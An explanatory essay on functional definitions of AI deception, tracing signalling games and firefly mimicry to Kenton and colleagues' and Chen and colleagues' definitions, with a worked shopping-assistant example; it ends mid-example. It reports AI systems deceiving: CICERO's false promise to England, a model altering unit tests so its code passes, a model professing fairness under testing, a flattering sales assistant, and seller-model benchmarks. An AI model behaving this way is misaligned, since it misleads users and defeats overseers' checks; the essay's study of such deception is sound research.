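# A functional definition of AI deception: signals, receiver beliefs and gain for the signaler

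## Signals, beliefs and the usual definition of deception

Deception by an artificial intelligence (AI) system is behaviour that misleads a person or another system and is more than a mistake. Researchers disagree about what else it must involve. An intentional definition requires that the deceiver mean to cause a false belief. A functional definition identifies deception by its effects and benefits, regardless of what the deceiver intended, if it intended anything. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a functional definition with three conditions: the receiver of a signal does something that benefits the system that sent it, the action makes sense given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the system's own. This definition draws on the study of animal communication and on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on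 what others decide.

### The sender-receiver game

In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis set out to show how signs can have conventional meanings even if nobody ever met to agree on them. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) recount in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that Lewis began with an easy case, the lantern code of the American revolutionary Paul Revere. One lantern meant the British were coming by land, and two meant they were coming by sea.

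Lewis turned such cases into a two-player game, which Skyrms (2008) describes in *Signals*. Chance first determines the state of the world, such as an attack by land or by sea. The signaler (Lewis's "sender") observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act based on it. Both players then get a payoff that depends on both the state and the act. In the lantern case the two players want the same thing, so each gets 1 if the defenders prepare on the correct side and 0 otherwise.

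A signaler's strategy is a rule that assigns a signal to each state, and a receiver's strategy is a rule that assigns an act to each signal. Two pairs of strategies work perfectly here. One uses Revere's code, and the other swaps the signals, so that two lanterns mean land and one means sea. Nothing about the lanterns makes either code better. Each pair is an equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) defines as an arrangement in which no player could improve his payoff by changing strategy alone. If the man in the tower switches codes but the riders on the far bank do not, every message sends the defenders to the wrong place.

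In his *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Godfrey-Smith points out that Lewis assumed rational players who already had thoughts about the world. Skyrms showed that the game needs little of this. Suppose the signaler has an urn for each state, holding red balls for one signal and black balls for the other, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, holding balls for the two acts. The signaler draws at random from the urn for the current state, and the receiver draws at random from the urn for the signal it receives. When the act suits the state, both put back the ball they drew and add another of the same colour. Skyrms cites a mathematical proof that in the simplest game, with two states, two signals and two acts, this mindless procedure arrives at a working code with probability one. Natural selection can also produce a working code over generations. The game therefore applies to bacteria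 as well as to people, and calling something a signaler implies nothing about its inner life.

### Credence, utility and best response

Players who want the same thing have no reason to mislead one another, so deception becomes interesting when their interests differ. One of Skyrms's games illustrates this. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis (Peter, not David) attach a story to it about an imaginary animal whose females come in three types. Terrestrial females can mate on dry land or on the beach, amphibious ones on the beach or in the water, and aquatic ones only in the water. A female knows her own type and signals to a male, who then picks the place. The table gives two utilities for each outcome, numbers for how good it is for her and for him, in that order.

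| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The male does not know which row he is in, but he has a credence in each type, a degree of belief written as a probability between 0 and 1. If the types are equally common, he starts with a credence of 1/3 in each. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by the credence in the state that would produce it. The water has an expected utility of (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 10), or about 6.7, compared with about 5.3 for the beach and about 3.3 for dry land. The water is therefore his best response, the act with the highest expected utility.

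Now suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal and aquatic females send another. A male who receives the first signal can rule out "aquatic", so his credences become 1/2 for terrestrial, 1/2 for amphibious and 0 for aquatic. His expected payoff is now 5 on dry land, 5 in the water and 8 on the beach, so he goes to the beach. The female gets 10 there, but she would have got only 2 if he had known her exact type and chosen the best place for himself. She gains by keeping him uncertain, and he does slightly worse than he would with full knowledge, even though he reasoned correctly from the information he had.

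If a signal raises the receiver's credence in both the signaler's true type and a false one, it is not obvious whether the signaler has misled the receiver. A signal is clearly misleading if it leaves the receiver's credences further from the truth than they were before, even if it doesn't produce outright belief. Fallis and Lewis observe that a large bet in poker may fail to convince anyone that the player holds a strong hand and still create enough doubt to make an opponent fold.

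The male does not have to do arithmetic either. Evolution or experience can give an animal the same habits that the calculation would lead to, and those habits are enough for the game.

### A signaler with no plan

The standard example of deception in nature is a firefly. Males of the genus *Photinus* fly at night, flashing a pattern specific to their species. A female perched below flashes back after a delay, also specific to the species, and the male flies down to her. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, give the same responses and eat the males that come.

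Naturalists had suspected this for some time before Lloyd (1965), in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris*, reported seeing it happen. Lloyd was looking for *Photinus* females by walking through their sites at night and imitating the males with a pocket flashlight, and on five occasions a *Photuris* answered. He watched one of them for half an hour in Florida in April 1965. The local *Photinus* males gave two short pulses about two seconds apart, and she replied with a single flash about a second after the second pulse, much as a female of their own species would. She answered twelve passing males. All of them were drawn towards her to some extent, eight came within about a metre, and the last landed about seven centimetres away. Lloyd checked with his light after another exchange of flashes, and the male was still a short distance from her. When he checked after the next exchange, she was holding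 the male and chewing.

All the parts of Lewis's game are present. The hidden state is the identity of whoever is flashing in the grass. The flash raises the male's credence, or the insect equivalent, that a mate is waiting, so he approaches and the female eats him. But there is no reason to think that she planned it. El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt (2009), in *Firefly Femmes Fatales*, attribute the skill to natural selection working on inherited variation over thousands or millions of generations. The behaviour can look cunning. A female *Photuris versicolor* can imitate the females of four prey species, picking the reply that fits the male in front of her, and *Photuris* females can alter the timing or brightness of their flashes when a male hesitates. A set of inherited responses, with some room for trial and error, would explain this without the female having any thought about what the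 male believes.

The trick often fails. In *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024) observed hunting females 92 times in a Mexican forest, and only nine of those observations ended in a capture. The males frequently stopped short and traded flashes for several minutes from less than a metre away, which they did not do when courting females of their own species.

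Approaching may well be a male's best available response to an answering female, even though she may be a predator. El-Hani and colleagues describe a count in which Lloyd followed 199 *Photinus* males for almost eleven miles. Two found a female of their own species, while eleven *Photuris* females answered. But El-Hani and colleagues also put the predators' capture rate at only 10 to 15 per cent, so eleven false answers would lead to roughly one or two deaths, compared with two chances to mate. A male needs more than seven nights on average to find a partner.

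### What philosophers usually require

Philosophers' definitions of human deception generally require more than a misled receiver and a signaler who gains. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews these definitions. Under the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. It includes intention because the dictionary definition, to cause someone to believe what is false, is too broad. Under the dictionary definition, a white wall deceives anyone who sees it under red light.

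Later work has adjusted the details. Thomas Carson counts it as deception to keep someone in a false belief they would otherwise have given up. One of Carson's versions also covers a deceiver who has no opinion about whether the belief is true. On that version, if Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her. Mahon adds that the deceiver must work through evidence. Writing a book that purports to prove that there are vampires in England can deceive its readers, but drugging someone into the same belief is some other kind of wrong. Carson and Mahon both still require deception to be intentional, while a minority, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, allow that a person can deceive without meaning to.

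The requirement is useful because it excludes accidents. Steffi tells Paul, correctly, that there is a talk on Friday on "Lewis and the Christians". She means David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. She has caused a false belief, but most people would say that she misled him by accident, not that she deceived him. Many philosophers use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether on purpose or not, and "deceive" only when it is done on purpose.

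Lying is different from deceiving. On the most widely accepted account, a person lies by making a statement she believes to be false to someone else, intending that person to believe it. The lie does not have to work. If Sophie knows she has homework today but tells Nicole she has none, and Nicole does not believe her, Sophie has still lied. She has also tried to deceive Nicole and failed, because "deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade", and applies only if the other person comes to hold the false belief. Deceiving also does not require a statement. A person can deceive without lying by packing a bag in plain view so that a thief thinks the house will soon be empty, or by wearing a wedding ring while unmarried.

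Some philosophers separate lying from deception still further. Carson describes a student who denies cheating to a dean who knows he cheated but punishes only those who confess. Carson calls the denial a lie even though the student does not expect the dean to believe it. Don Fallis, in *Lying and Deception*, notes that several philosophers now reject the intention to deceive as a requirement for lying. That argument is only about lying and does not change the usual definition of deceiving.

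Under the usual definition, the firefly does not deceive, because she has no intentions about anyone's beliefs. Fallis and Lewis count this against the definition. They accept that something has to separate deception from accident, and they think the signaler's benefit can do it. If misleading flashes bring in food, selection favours the females that produce them, so it is no accident that males are misled. Most researchers on animal deception use the same criterion.

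Few people think that a firefly plans anything, but people disagree about language models, which write text one fragment at a time. Chen and colleagues describe the central debate over definitions as whether it makes sense to attribute an intention to mislead to a model at all. Researchers have tried to define intention for such systems, but even if a model can have intentions, they still need a way to detect them. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses two coins. One settles whether it writes that it will or will not trade on insider information, and the other whether it writes that it will or will not admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program writes that it will trade and will not admit it, though nothing in it selected those words for their effect on anybody. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties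 with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have some grasp of what its owner believes, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. Its owner could get some evidence by acting plainly sceptical and seeing whether it keeps whining. Comparable tests are possible on a language model, but interpreting them requires establishing what the model believes and wants, which Smith and colleagues consider difficult at best and at worst a question without a determinate answer. Some researchers look for intentions in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but it is uncertain whether that text amounts to genuine intention. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, reviewed experiments on whether AI systems covertly pursue goals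 of their own and judged many of the methods too loose to support strong claims either way.

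## The three-condition definition and where it came from

Biologists who study animal signals faced the problem of identifying intention long before language models existed. They can measure how an alarm call affects the birds that hear it, but they cannot find out what the caller intended, so some of them defined deception by its effects. AI researchers adopted one such definition in 2021, and Chen and colleagues revised it in 2025. Each change in the wording also changed which signals count as deceptive.

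### False alarms and honest mistakes

Early students of animal behaviour often assumed that animals signal to share reliable information, for the good of the group or the species. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued instead that, because natural selection favours whatever helps the individual, an animal signals to get the receiver to do something that benefits the signaler. On their view, any information the signal passes on is likely to be false.

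That view creates a puzzle, because if signals are mostly false, receivers should stop responding to them and signalling would become pointless. Yet animals signal all the time. Searcy and Nowicki set out to solve this puzzle in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005). To find out how honest animal signals are, they needed a definition of deception that biologists could apply to animals whose minds they could not examine. They also thought that mental states were largely irrelevant to the puzzle. A false alarm has the same advantages and disadvantages whether or not the caller can form an intention.

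They started from Robert Mitchell's 1986 definition. Under that definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaler and responds in a way that is appropriate if Y means X, but X is not the case. For example, Y could be an alarm call and X the presence of a predator. Animals usually give the call when a predator is near, and those that hear it usually flee, which is appropriate if there is a predator. If an animal gives the call when there is no predator and the others flee, it has deceived them.

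Here, a signal Y "means" X to the receiver if signalers usually produce Y when X is true and the receiver responds to Y in a way that suits X. This use of "means" does not refer to anything in an animal's mind, and a biologist can check both conditions by observing enough calls.

Mitchell saw a difficulty with this definition. An animal that mistakes a falling branch for a hawk and gives the alarm also meets it, and most people would call that an error. Searcy and Nowicki's solution was to require that the signaler benefit from the response. Mitchell had been uneasy about the idea of benefit, because it tends to mean whatever a human observer thinks is good for the animal. Searcy and Nowicki replied that evolutionary biologists have a more exact meaning for it: an action benefits an animal if it increases the share of the animal's genes in later generations. Their definition has three parts:

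1. A receiver registers something, Y, from a signaler.
2. The receiver's response (a) benefits the signaler and (b) is appropriate if Y means X.
3. X is not the case.

The female *Photuris* firefly meets all three conditions. To a male of another species, her flash usually means that a female of his own species is waiting, and flying towards it is appropriate if one is. No female of his species is there, and his approach brings the *Photuris* female a meal.

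The benefit requirement excludes most errors, but not those that happen to benefit the signaler. If an animal mistakes a branch for a hawk, gives an alarm call, and then happens to eat the food the others left behind, that call meets the definition. This matters less to a biologist, who studies how selection affects a kind of signal over many generations, than to someone judging a single answer from an AI system.

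Searcy and Nowicki also decided against counting silence as deception. Other biologists had argued that an animal deceives if it fails to signal where it normally would and gains by keeping quiet. Most of the examples involved food. Suppose an animal calls when it finds more food than it can eat and keeps quiet about smaller finds. Its call still reliably means "a lot of food here". Others would benefit from hearing about the small finds too, but the animal has not broken its convention. Searcy and Nowicki saw even less reason to count silence in fights and courtship, where nobody expects cooperation.

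### From animals to language agents

In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind applied this definition to AI. They used "language agent" to mean a machine-learning system that can act only by producing text. They were interested in systems that learn to deceive people although no human wanted them to. For example, a negotiating agent that researchers trained in 2017 by having it practise against itself learned to deceive without anyone designing it to.

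Kenton and colleagues considered simply calling every unreliable signal deceptive. But Searcy and Nowicki call a signal reliable only if it tells receivers something they benefit from knowing, so a true statement that was of no use to anyone would count as deceptive. Kenton and colleagues therefore kept the longer definition, with an AI system as the signaler and a person as the receiver, and changed it only so that what the receiver registers can include "the withholding of a signal". They reasoned that people want AI systems to cooperate with them, whereas biologists do not expect rival animals to cooperate, so an assistant's silence can be deceptive even where a competitor's would be acceptable.

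The definition keeps the benefit requirement for a practical reason. Errors have many causes, including chance, and developers may never eliminate every error. But developers have some control over what benefits a system. If a system misleads people because their responses earn it a higher reward, changing the reward may stop the behavior. Benefit should also be easier to measure in an AI system than in an animal, because developers choose the system's training objective. It is not obvious, though, that this objective is the right measure.

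The definition does not require that the receiver be harmed, so it covers white lies. Suppose a fitness assistant exaggerates a beginner's progress, which encourages her to keep training and to give the assistant a high rating. The assistant has deceived her even though she is better off. Searcy and Nowicki's wording has the same implication, but Kenton and colleagues endorse it explicitly. They want to know whether an AI system's statements are true even when an untruth would help the listener, and they think the system could usually provide the same help honestly. However, the definition covers only white lies that benefit the system. If the assistant gained nothing from the beginner's extra training, Kenton and colleagues would have to classify its exaggeration as an error.

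They also wrote a companion definition of manipulation, which helps explain the requirement that the response be appropriate. Manipulation also involves a response that benefits the agent, but the person responds because the agent has bypassed her rational deliberation, put her into a faulty mental state or threatened her with some bad consequence. A chatbot that threatens to stop talking to a lonely user unless he complies may be telling the truth, and he gives in because of the pressure. Someone who has been deceived, by contrast, does what would be sensible if things were as the signal suggested. The two categories overlap, since a false belief is one kind of faulty mental state.

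### The 2025 definition

Chen and colleagues thought that earlier functional definitions worked well for a single act, such as a bluff, but less well for deception that develops over time, as the receiver's beliefs change and the signaler adapts. Their own definition therefore has time in it. At time step t, a signaler sends a signal Yₜ to a receiver. The receiver forms a belief Xₜ about the underlying state of things and then takes an action Aₜ. The signal Yₜ is deceptive if three conditions hold:

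- (i) The gain condition: Aₜ gives the signaler an actual or potential gain in utility, which can be short-term or long-term, direct or indirect.
- (ii) The rationality condition: Aₜ is a rational response to the belief Xₜ, under some model of bounded rationality or of decision-making.
- (iii) The misalignment condition: Xₜ is "objectively misaligned with the signaler's belief", although it may not be false.

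Bounded rationality is decision-making that is sensible given limited information, time and computing power. The receiver's action has to make sense given the receiver's belief, but the receiver does not have to be a perfect reasoner.

The largest change in the definition's history is in the meaning of X. In Searcy and Nowicki's definition, X is a state of the world, such as the presence of a predator, and deception requires that X be untrue. In the 2025 definition, Xₜ is what the receiver believes, and it is compared with what the signaler believes. The signaler therefore needs a belief, or at least something that can function as one, which the biologists' definition did not require. To apply the new definition to the firefly, a biologist would have to say that the firefly in some sense represents herself as a predator and not as a mate.

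The gain condition is looser than before, because a potential gain is enough. Kenton and colleagues had a human receiver in mind, while Chen and colleagues also allow the receiver to be another AI system or an evaluation process. In one of their examples, a language model A sends a prompt to a language model B. B draws a conclusion that differs from what A believes and then does something that benefits A, so A has deceived B. They also count it as deception when a model alters unit tests, the small checks programmers use to see whether code works, so that its own code passes. It is harder to say what the receiver believes in that case, unless the receiver is the person who reads the test results.

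### The shopping assistant

Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant that earns 10 whenever a customer buys a certain phone, and nothing otherwise. A customer is not sure whether the phone's battery will last. If she buys the phone, she gains 40 if the battery lasts and loses 60 if it fails. If she does not buy it, she gets 0.

Let c be her credence that the battery will last. The expected value of buying is 40c − 60(1 − c) = 100c − 60. She buys the phone if this is above zero, which means c is above 0.6.

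She starts with a credence of 0.5 that the battery is built to last. The assistant's credence is only 0.1, but it tells her the battery is built to last, and her credence rises to 0.8.

| Credence that the battery lasts | Expected value of buying, for the customer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (the assistant's) | −50 |
| 0.5 (the customer's, before the message) | −10 |
| 0.8 (the customer's, after the message) | +20 |

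The signal Yₜ is the message, the belief Xₜ is the customer's credence of 0.8, and the action Aₜ is the purchase. The gain condition holds because she would not have bought the phone at a credence of 0.5, so the message raises the assistant's earnings from 0 to 10. The rationality condition holds because, at a credence of 0.8, buying has an expected value of 20 and not buying has a value of 0. The misalignment condition holds because her credence is now 0.7 away from the assistant's, up from 0.4 before the message. The message is therefore deceptive, whether or not the assistant meant to mislead her.

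Under the two earlier definitions, Y would be the message and X would be "the battery will last". The assistant would have deceived the customer only if the battery failed, so these numbers would not be enough to determine whether deception occurred.

Chen and colleagues are not consistent about this difference. The abstract of their survey describes AI deception as systems that "induce false beliefs to secure self-beneficial outcomes". Their executive summary and the paragraph after the formal definition also refer to false beliefs, and their discussion of models that perform inconsistently describes the three conditions as requiring "objectively false beliefs". But the misalignment condition as they wrote it does not require false beliefs, and neither does their example of models A and B, where it is enough that B's conclusion differs from what A believes. Someone who read only the summary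 would come away with a narrower definition than the formal one.

### Deception over many steps

The second part of the 2025 definition covers longer interactions, in which the signaler sends a series of signals, from Y₁ to the last one at step T. These signals gradually shape the receiver's belief, written bₜ at each step. Chen and colleagues call the interaction "sustained deception" if the path of these beliefs persistently diverges from the truth in a way that increases or could increase the signaler's utility. The standard for a series of signals is the truth, whereas for a single signal it is the signaler's belief.

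The shopping assistant shows why someone might want to judge a whole conversation. Suppose it sends three mildly encouraging messages instead of one bold one, and they raise the customer's credence from 0.5 to 0.54, 0.58 and then 0.62. The expected value of buying rises from −10 to −6, −2 and then +2. She buys the phone after the third message, so only that message seems to have benefited the assistant. But it raised her credence by only 0.04 and would not have produced a sale without the other two. The first two messages can meet the gain condition only because it allows for potential gains. If the battery is going to fail, the conversation as a whole is a much clearer case of deception, since every message moved her credence further from the truth and together they raised it enough for her to buy.

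Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured something close to this. In one of their four tasks, a language model plays a seller who knows the true features of a house, such as its size and whether it has a garage, and tries to persuade a buyer, played by another model, to come to a showing. A third model reads the conversation and estimates what the buyer believes about each feature. To score a conversation, the researchers add up how far the buyer's final beliefs are from the truth, subtract the same total for the buyer's initial beliefs, and divide by the number of messages the seller sent. A positive score means the buyer's beliefs ended up further from the truth than they started.

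They then asked 20 people to rate the deceptiveness of a total of 60 conversations from the four tasks. The belief scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the human ratings, compared with 0.61 for a count of the seller's false statements and 0.67 for a count of the messages that a language model had judged deceptive. People apparently care about what the listener ends up believing, not only about whether each sentence is true. But the sample was small, and a measure of how much the listener's beliefs moved, whether towards the truth or away from it, came close at 0.74.

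The score also differs from sustained deception as Chen and colleagues define it. It compares only the start and end of a conversation, so a seller who misled the buyer for ten messages and then corrected every false claim would not get a positive score. If the buyer had been unsure about the house at the start, the score would be negative, as it would be for a seller who had only informed the buyer. The score also leaves out the seller's gain. Because the seller knows the true features of the house, the experiment cannot distinguish a buyer whose beliefs are far from the truth from one whose beliefs are far from the seller's.

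*LH-Deception* (2025) describes a simulation in which one model carries out a long series of connected tasks and reports to another model that acts as its supervisor. The first model's early work limits what it can do later. An independent auditor then reads the full history and marks any deception, because a test of a single answer could miss a story that the model builds up over many reports.

### The alternatives that Chen and colleagues rejected

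Chen and colleagues compare their approach with three others. One is a semantic definition, under which deceiving means putting forward a false proposition. They object that this leaves out ways of misleading people other than explicit statements. It also makes deception hard to distinguish from hallucination, where a model produces content that is nonsensical or has no basis in its sources, since both can result in false statements.

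Their case against intentional definitions is more modest. They accept that analysing intentions is essential when a system has openly adversarial goals or when its written reasoning suggests a strategy, and they describe their own definition as a complement to that work. They say its advantage is that researchers can detect deception without first settling whether a model has mental states. Researchers don't have to establish an intention to deceive, but the misalignment condition still depends on what the signaler believes, which may be just as hard to establish.

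Game-theoretic definitions treat deception as a rational strategy for influencing an opponent who has less information. Chen and colleagues argue that these definitions assume full rationality and so overlook deception with no strategy behind it, which can result from accidents of training. They also find them less suitable for social settings with onlookers or changing norms. The first objection is too broad, because Skyrms's players who draw balls from urns have no strategy either and are a standard part of the theory of signalling games. The 2025 definition also keeps a good deal of game theory. Its signaler has a utility, and its receiver responds rationally to a belief, although Chen and colleagues relax what "rationally" means.

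A definition that leaves out intention needs another way to separate deception from errors that happen to benefit the model. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that makes up references only because it has no access to real ones. They call this an error, even if a user happens to be impressed and gives the model positive feedback, because the benefit is a by-product. It becomes deception when the model consistently uses false information to gain trust or influence decisions. They list three signs of this: the model is more likely to send the signal when the signal is more useful to it, the signal recurs in similar situations, and experiments show that the signal affects the receiver's belief and action and the resulting gain. They apply the same reasoning to what Hicks and colleagues call "bullshit", text produced with indifference to the truth. It counts as deception only if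 the benefits come from a reliable pattern and not from coincidence.

This is a sensible way to separate the cases, but it adds to the definition, because the three conditions classify a single signal and don't refer to a pattern. The shopping assistant's message meets all three the first time the assistant sends it. To check for signs of strategy, the shop could stop rewarding the assistant for sales, or reward it for selling a different phone, and see whether it still praises this battery. If it praised every battery regardless of the reward, that would suggest an error, going by Chen and colleagues' discussion of hallucination, but the original message would still be deceptive under their formal conditions.

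### False beliefs and outcomes other than truth

Another well-known definition is from Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), whose survey is also called *AI Deception*. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in order to promote some outcome other than truth. Like Chen and colleagues, they do not require that an AI system literally have beliefs or goals. They ask whether it regularly behaves in ways that would count as deceptive in a human, and whether it does so because its training or functioning promotes something other than accuracy, such as winning a game, pleasing users or imitating text.

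The two definitions often agree. One of Park and colleagues' main examples is CICERO, Meta's system for playing *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players make and break alliances. Playing as France, CICERO arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany it was ready to attack. England's false belief served CICERO's aim of winning, so this counts as deception under Park and colleagues' definition. It also meets the three conditions. England's belief did not match CICERO's plan, a player who trusts a promise of help has good reason to leave that side less defended, and a weaker defence made the attack easier.

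The two definitions differ on some other cases. Language models trained on human writing may repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. Park and colleagues count this as deception because the system produces false beliefs by imitating text rather than pursuing the truth. They do not require that anyone's response benefit the system. Under the 2025 definition, the claim about knuckles would be deceptive only if the model believed something different and the reader did something that benefited the model. Park and colleagues' definition is stricter about the shopping assistant, because it requires the customer's belief to be false and one message to one customer does not make a pattern.

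Shkolnikov thinks Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model behaves as it does. A model may repeat a misconception because it was common in the training data, which is different from choosing a false sentence for its effect on the reader. The gain condition in the 2025 definition only partly captures this distinction, because a model can benefit from a false sentence that it produced for some other reason.

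A brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which lists both surveys among its resources, describes AI deception as a system misleading people or other systems about "what it knows, intends, or can do". This description is broader in that it does not require the system to gain anything, but narrower in that it covers only facts about the system itself. The shopping assistant's message would qualify because it gives a false impression of what the assistant knows about the battery. A false impression of the battery alone would not be enough.

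## The gain condition: what counts as a benefit to an AI system

A signal can mislead by accident, but one that repeatedly misleads people in the same way usually has a cause, and the gain condition assumes that this cause is the benefit to the signaler. Fallis and Lewis concede that such a condition is unusual in a definition, since ideally one could say what deception is without saying why it occurs. They include it because they think a deceptive signal differs from a merely misleading one in that something explains why the signaler sends it. That explanation is usually natural selection in animals and training in AI systems, since training makes outputs that score well more likely.

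If the gain condition is meant to explain why a system sends a signal, the gain has to influence the process that shapes the signal. A shop may earn money from its AI assistant's false praise of a battery, but if nobody keeps, copies or retrains the assistant because of those earnings, they cannot explain the praise.

The gain condition also needs to exclude fewer cases in the 2025 definition than in Searcy and Nowicki's. When an animal mistakes a branch for a hawk and gives the alarm, the call doesn't count as deception under Searcy and Nowicki's definition only because the caller doesn't benefit. Under the 2025 definition, the misalignment condition already excludes this sincere mistake, because the caller and the animals that flee have the same belief. The gain condition only has to exclude signals that accidentally differ from the signaler's belief, such as when a model has the right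 closing time for a museum in its notes but writes the wrong one.

### Four candidates for a model's utility

Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring an AI system's benefit against one of two objectives. The first is the objective its developers trained it on, such as a lower loss (the penalty a model gets for predicting text badly) or a higher reward. Because the system may have learned to pursue a different objective, the second is one that researchers infer from how it behaves in situations unlike its training. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, use the goal that the prompt gives the model. The survey *AI Deception* does not use a single measure. Its examples of benefits include rewards, good evaluations and continued usage, though continued usage mainly benefits the company that sells the model.

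The shopping assistant earned 10 for every sale, and that number could stand for any of these. Suppose a software company trained the model on users' end-of-chat ratings. The shop then installed it with a prompt to help customers find a phone that suits them. The shop gets 10 from each sale and loses 30 on each return. Its staff have noticed that the assistant agrees with whatever customers seem to hope. A customer hopes the battery will last, the assistant says it will (though its credence is only 0.1), and she buys the phone.

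| Candidate utility | Is the purchase a gain? |
|---|---|
| Training reward (users' ratings) | No, although a high rating would be |
| Objective inferred from behaviour (pleasing customers) | No, although a pleased reply would be |
| Goal in the prompt (finding a suitable phone) | No, because the phone probably doesn't suit her |
| The shop's commercial interest | Yes, at least on the day of the sale |

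If the shop changed the prompt to "sell as many of these phones as you can", the purchase would become a gain under the prompt as well, though the training reward would not change. So whether the same message and purchase count as deception can depend on which utility is used to measure gain.

A model that people are using is often no longer in training, so nothing a customer does can raise its reward. This limits training reward as a measure of gain, although it seems the most objective choice because developers choose it and can measure it. The reward can still explain a message if similar messages earned high ratings during training, but then the relevant gain is in the past. Training loss is a worse measure, because when developers train a model only to predict text, its loss depends on how well its predictions match the text. Readers' responses don't affect that loss, so nothing the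 model writes could meet the gain condition.

An inferred objective deals better with systems that learned something their developers did not want, but it risks making the definition circular. Kenton and colleagues describe an approach in which researchers may treat a system as pursuing an objective as long as this predicts its behaviour well. An assistant might, for example, have picked up a habit of saying that every battery lasts. The objective "make people believe that batteries last" would predict this behaviour perfectly, so every false statement would count as a gain. To avoid this, researchers would have to infer the objective from something other than the statements they are trying to classify.

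The goal in a prompt is easy to identify, but prompts often contain several goals, and some contain none that a customer's purchase could advance. Commercial interest is too broad, because almost anything a customer does can matter to a company. It also explains the model's behaviour only if the company acts on it. Chen and colleagues give an example of this, in which a model's disregard for the truth makes its answers more engaging and the higher usage figures influence whether the model stays in service.

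None of the four utilities is right for every case. Anyone who claims that an AI system has deceived someone should state which utility they are assuming and how it affects what the system writes.

### Potential and indirect gains

Even with the utility settled, the gain condition is very broad, because a potential or indirect gain is enough. It therefore covers deception that builds up over several messages, but also many other cases.

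Suppose a model has the right closing time for a museum, five o'clock, but writes six. The visitor thanks it, plans her afternoon around the answer and finds the museum closed. She acted reasonably on a belief that differed from the model's information, so only the gain condition could keep this slip from counting as deception. Yet her thanks may lead to a good rating, and a satisfied user is slightly more likely to come back. Chen and colleagues list both continued usage and positive evaluations as benefits, in an example about a model that professes fairness when tested and then behaves unfairly. If a slightly higher chance of further use is enough, almost any answer that a user accepts brings a potential gain, and the condition can no longer separate slips like this one from deception.

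One repair would be to replace potential gain with expected gain. Suppose a customer puts the phone on her wish list, and one in five customers who do this later buy it. If each sale is worth 10, her action has an expected value of 2. The calculation should also include losses. Suppose the museum visitor's thanks are worth 1 to the model's maker, but there is a 0.3 chance that she gives up on the model and the maker loses 10. The slip then has an expected value of 1 − 3 = −2, so the gain condition excludes it.

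Whether the shop gains depends on how far ahead we look. It earns 10 on the day it sells the phone. But by the assistant's own estimate, the battery has a 0.9 chance of failing, and if half of the customers whose battery fails return the phone, the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.5 × 30 = 13.5. Over the life of the phone, the sale is worth −3.5. Chen and colleagues' wording allows either figure. If the gain is supposed to explain the signal, the sensible period is the one whose results affect the assistant. A shop that adjusts its assistant every week to increase that week's sales will encourage the false message, even though the message loses money in the end.

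### Gain compared with what?

A gain is a difference between two outcomes, so it needs a baseline. The baseline could be what the assistant would have earned if it had sent no signal, if it had been honest, or if the customer had known the truth. In each row of the next table, the assistant says that the battery will last and the customer buys the phone. She buys whenever her credence that the battery will last is above 0.6. An honest assistant would have lowered that credence to 0.1.

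| Her credence before the message | What the battery does | Gain over no signal | Gain over honesty | Gain over full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fails | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | Fails | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | Lasts | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Lasts | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The baselines give the same result only in the first row. A customer who starts at 0.7 would have bought the phone anyway, so the assistant gains nothing over silence by sending the message, although the message may stop her from looking for better information. If the battery does last, she would also have bought the phone with full knowledge, so the assistant gains nothing on that baseline, even though it told her something it thought was probably false.

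Skyrms compares the signaler's payoff with what it would have been if the receiver had been fully informed. Fallis and Lewis argue against this using another version of the mating game, in which all females are either terrestrial or amphibious and the two types are equally common. The female's utility comes first and the male's second.

| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
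| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Females send one of three signals: "land", "water" or "neutral". Terrestrial females send "land" three quarters of the time and "neutral" the rest. Amphibious females send "land" three eighths of the time, "water" three eighths and "neutral" a quarter. A male who receives "land" has a credence of 2/3 that the female is terrestrial, so he chooses dry land, where he expects a payoff of about 6.7. If he receives "water", he chooses the water. "Neutral" leaves his credences at 1/2 each, and he chooses the beach.

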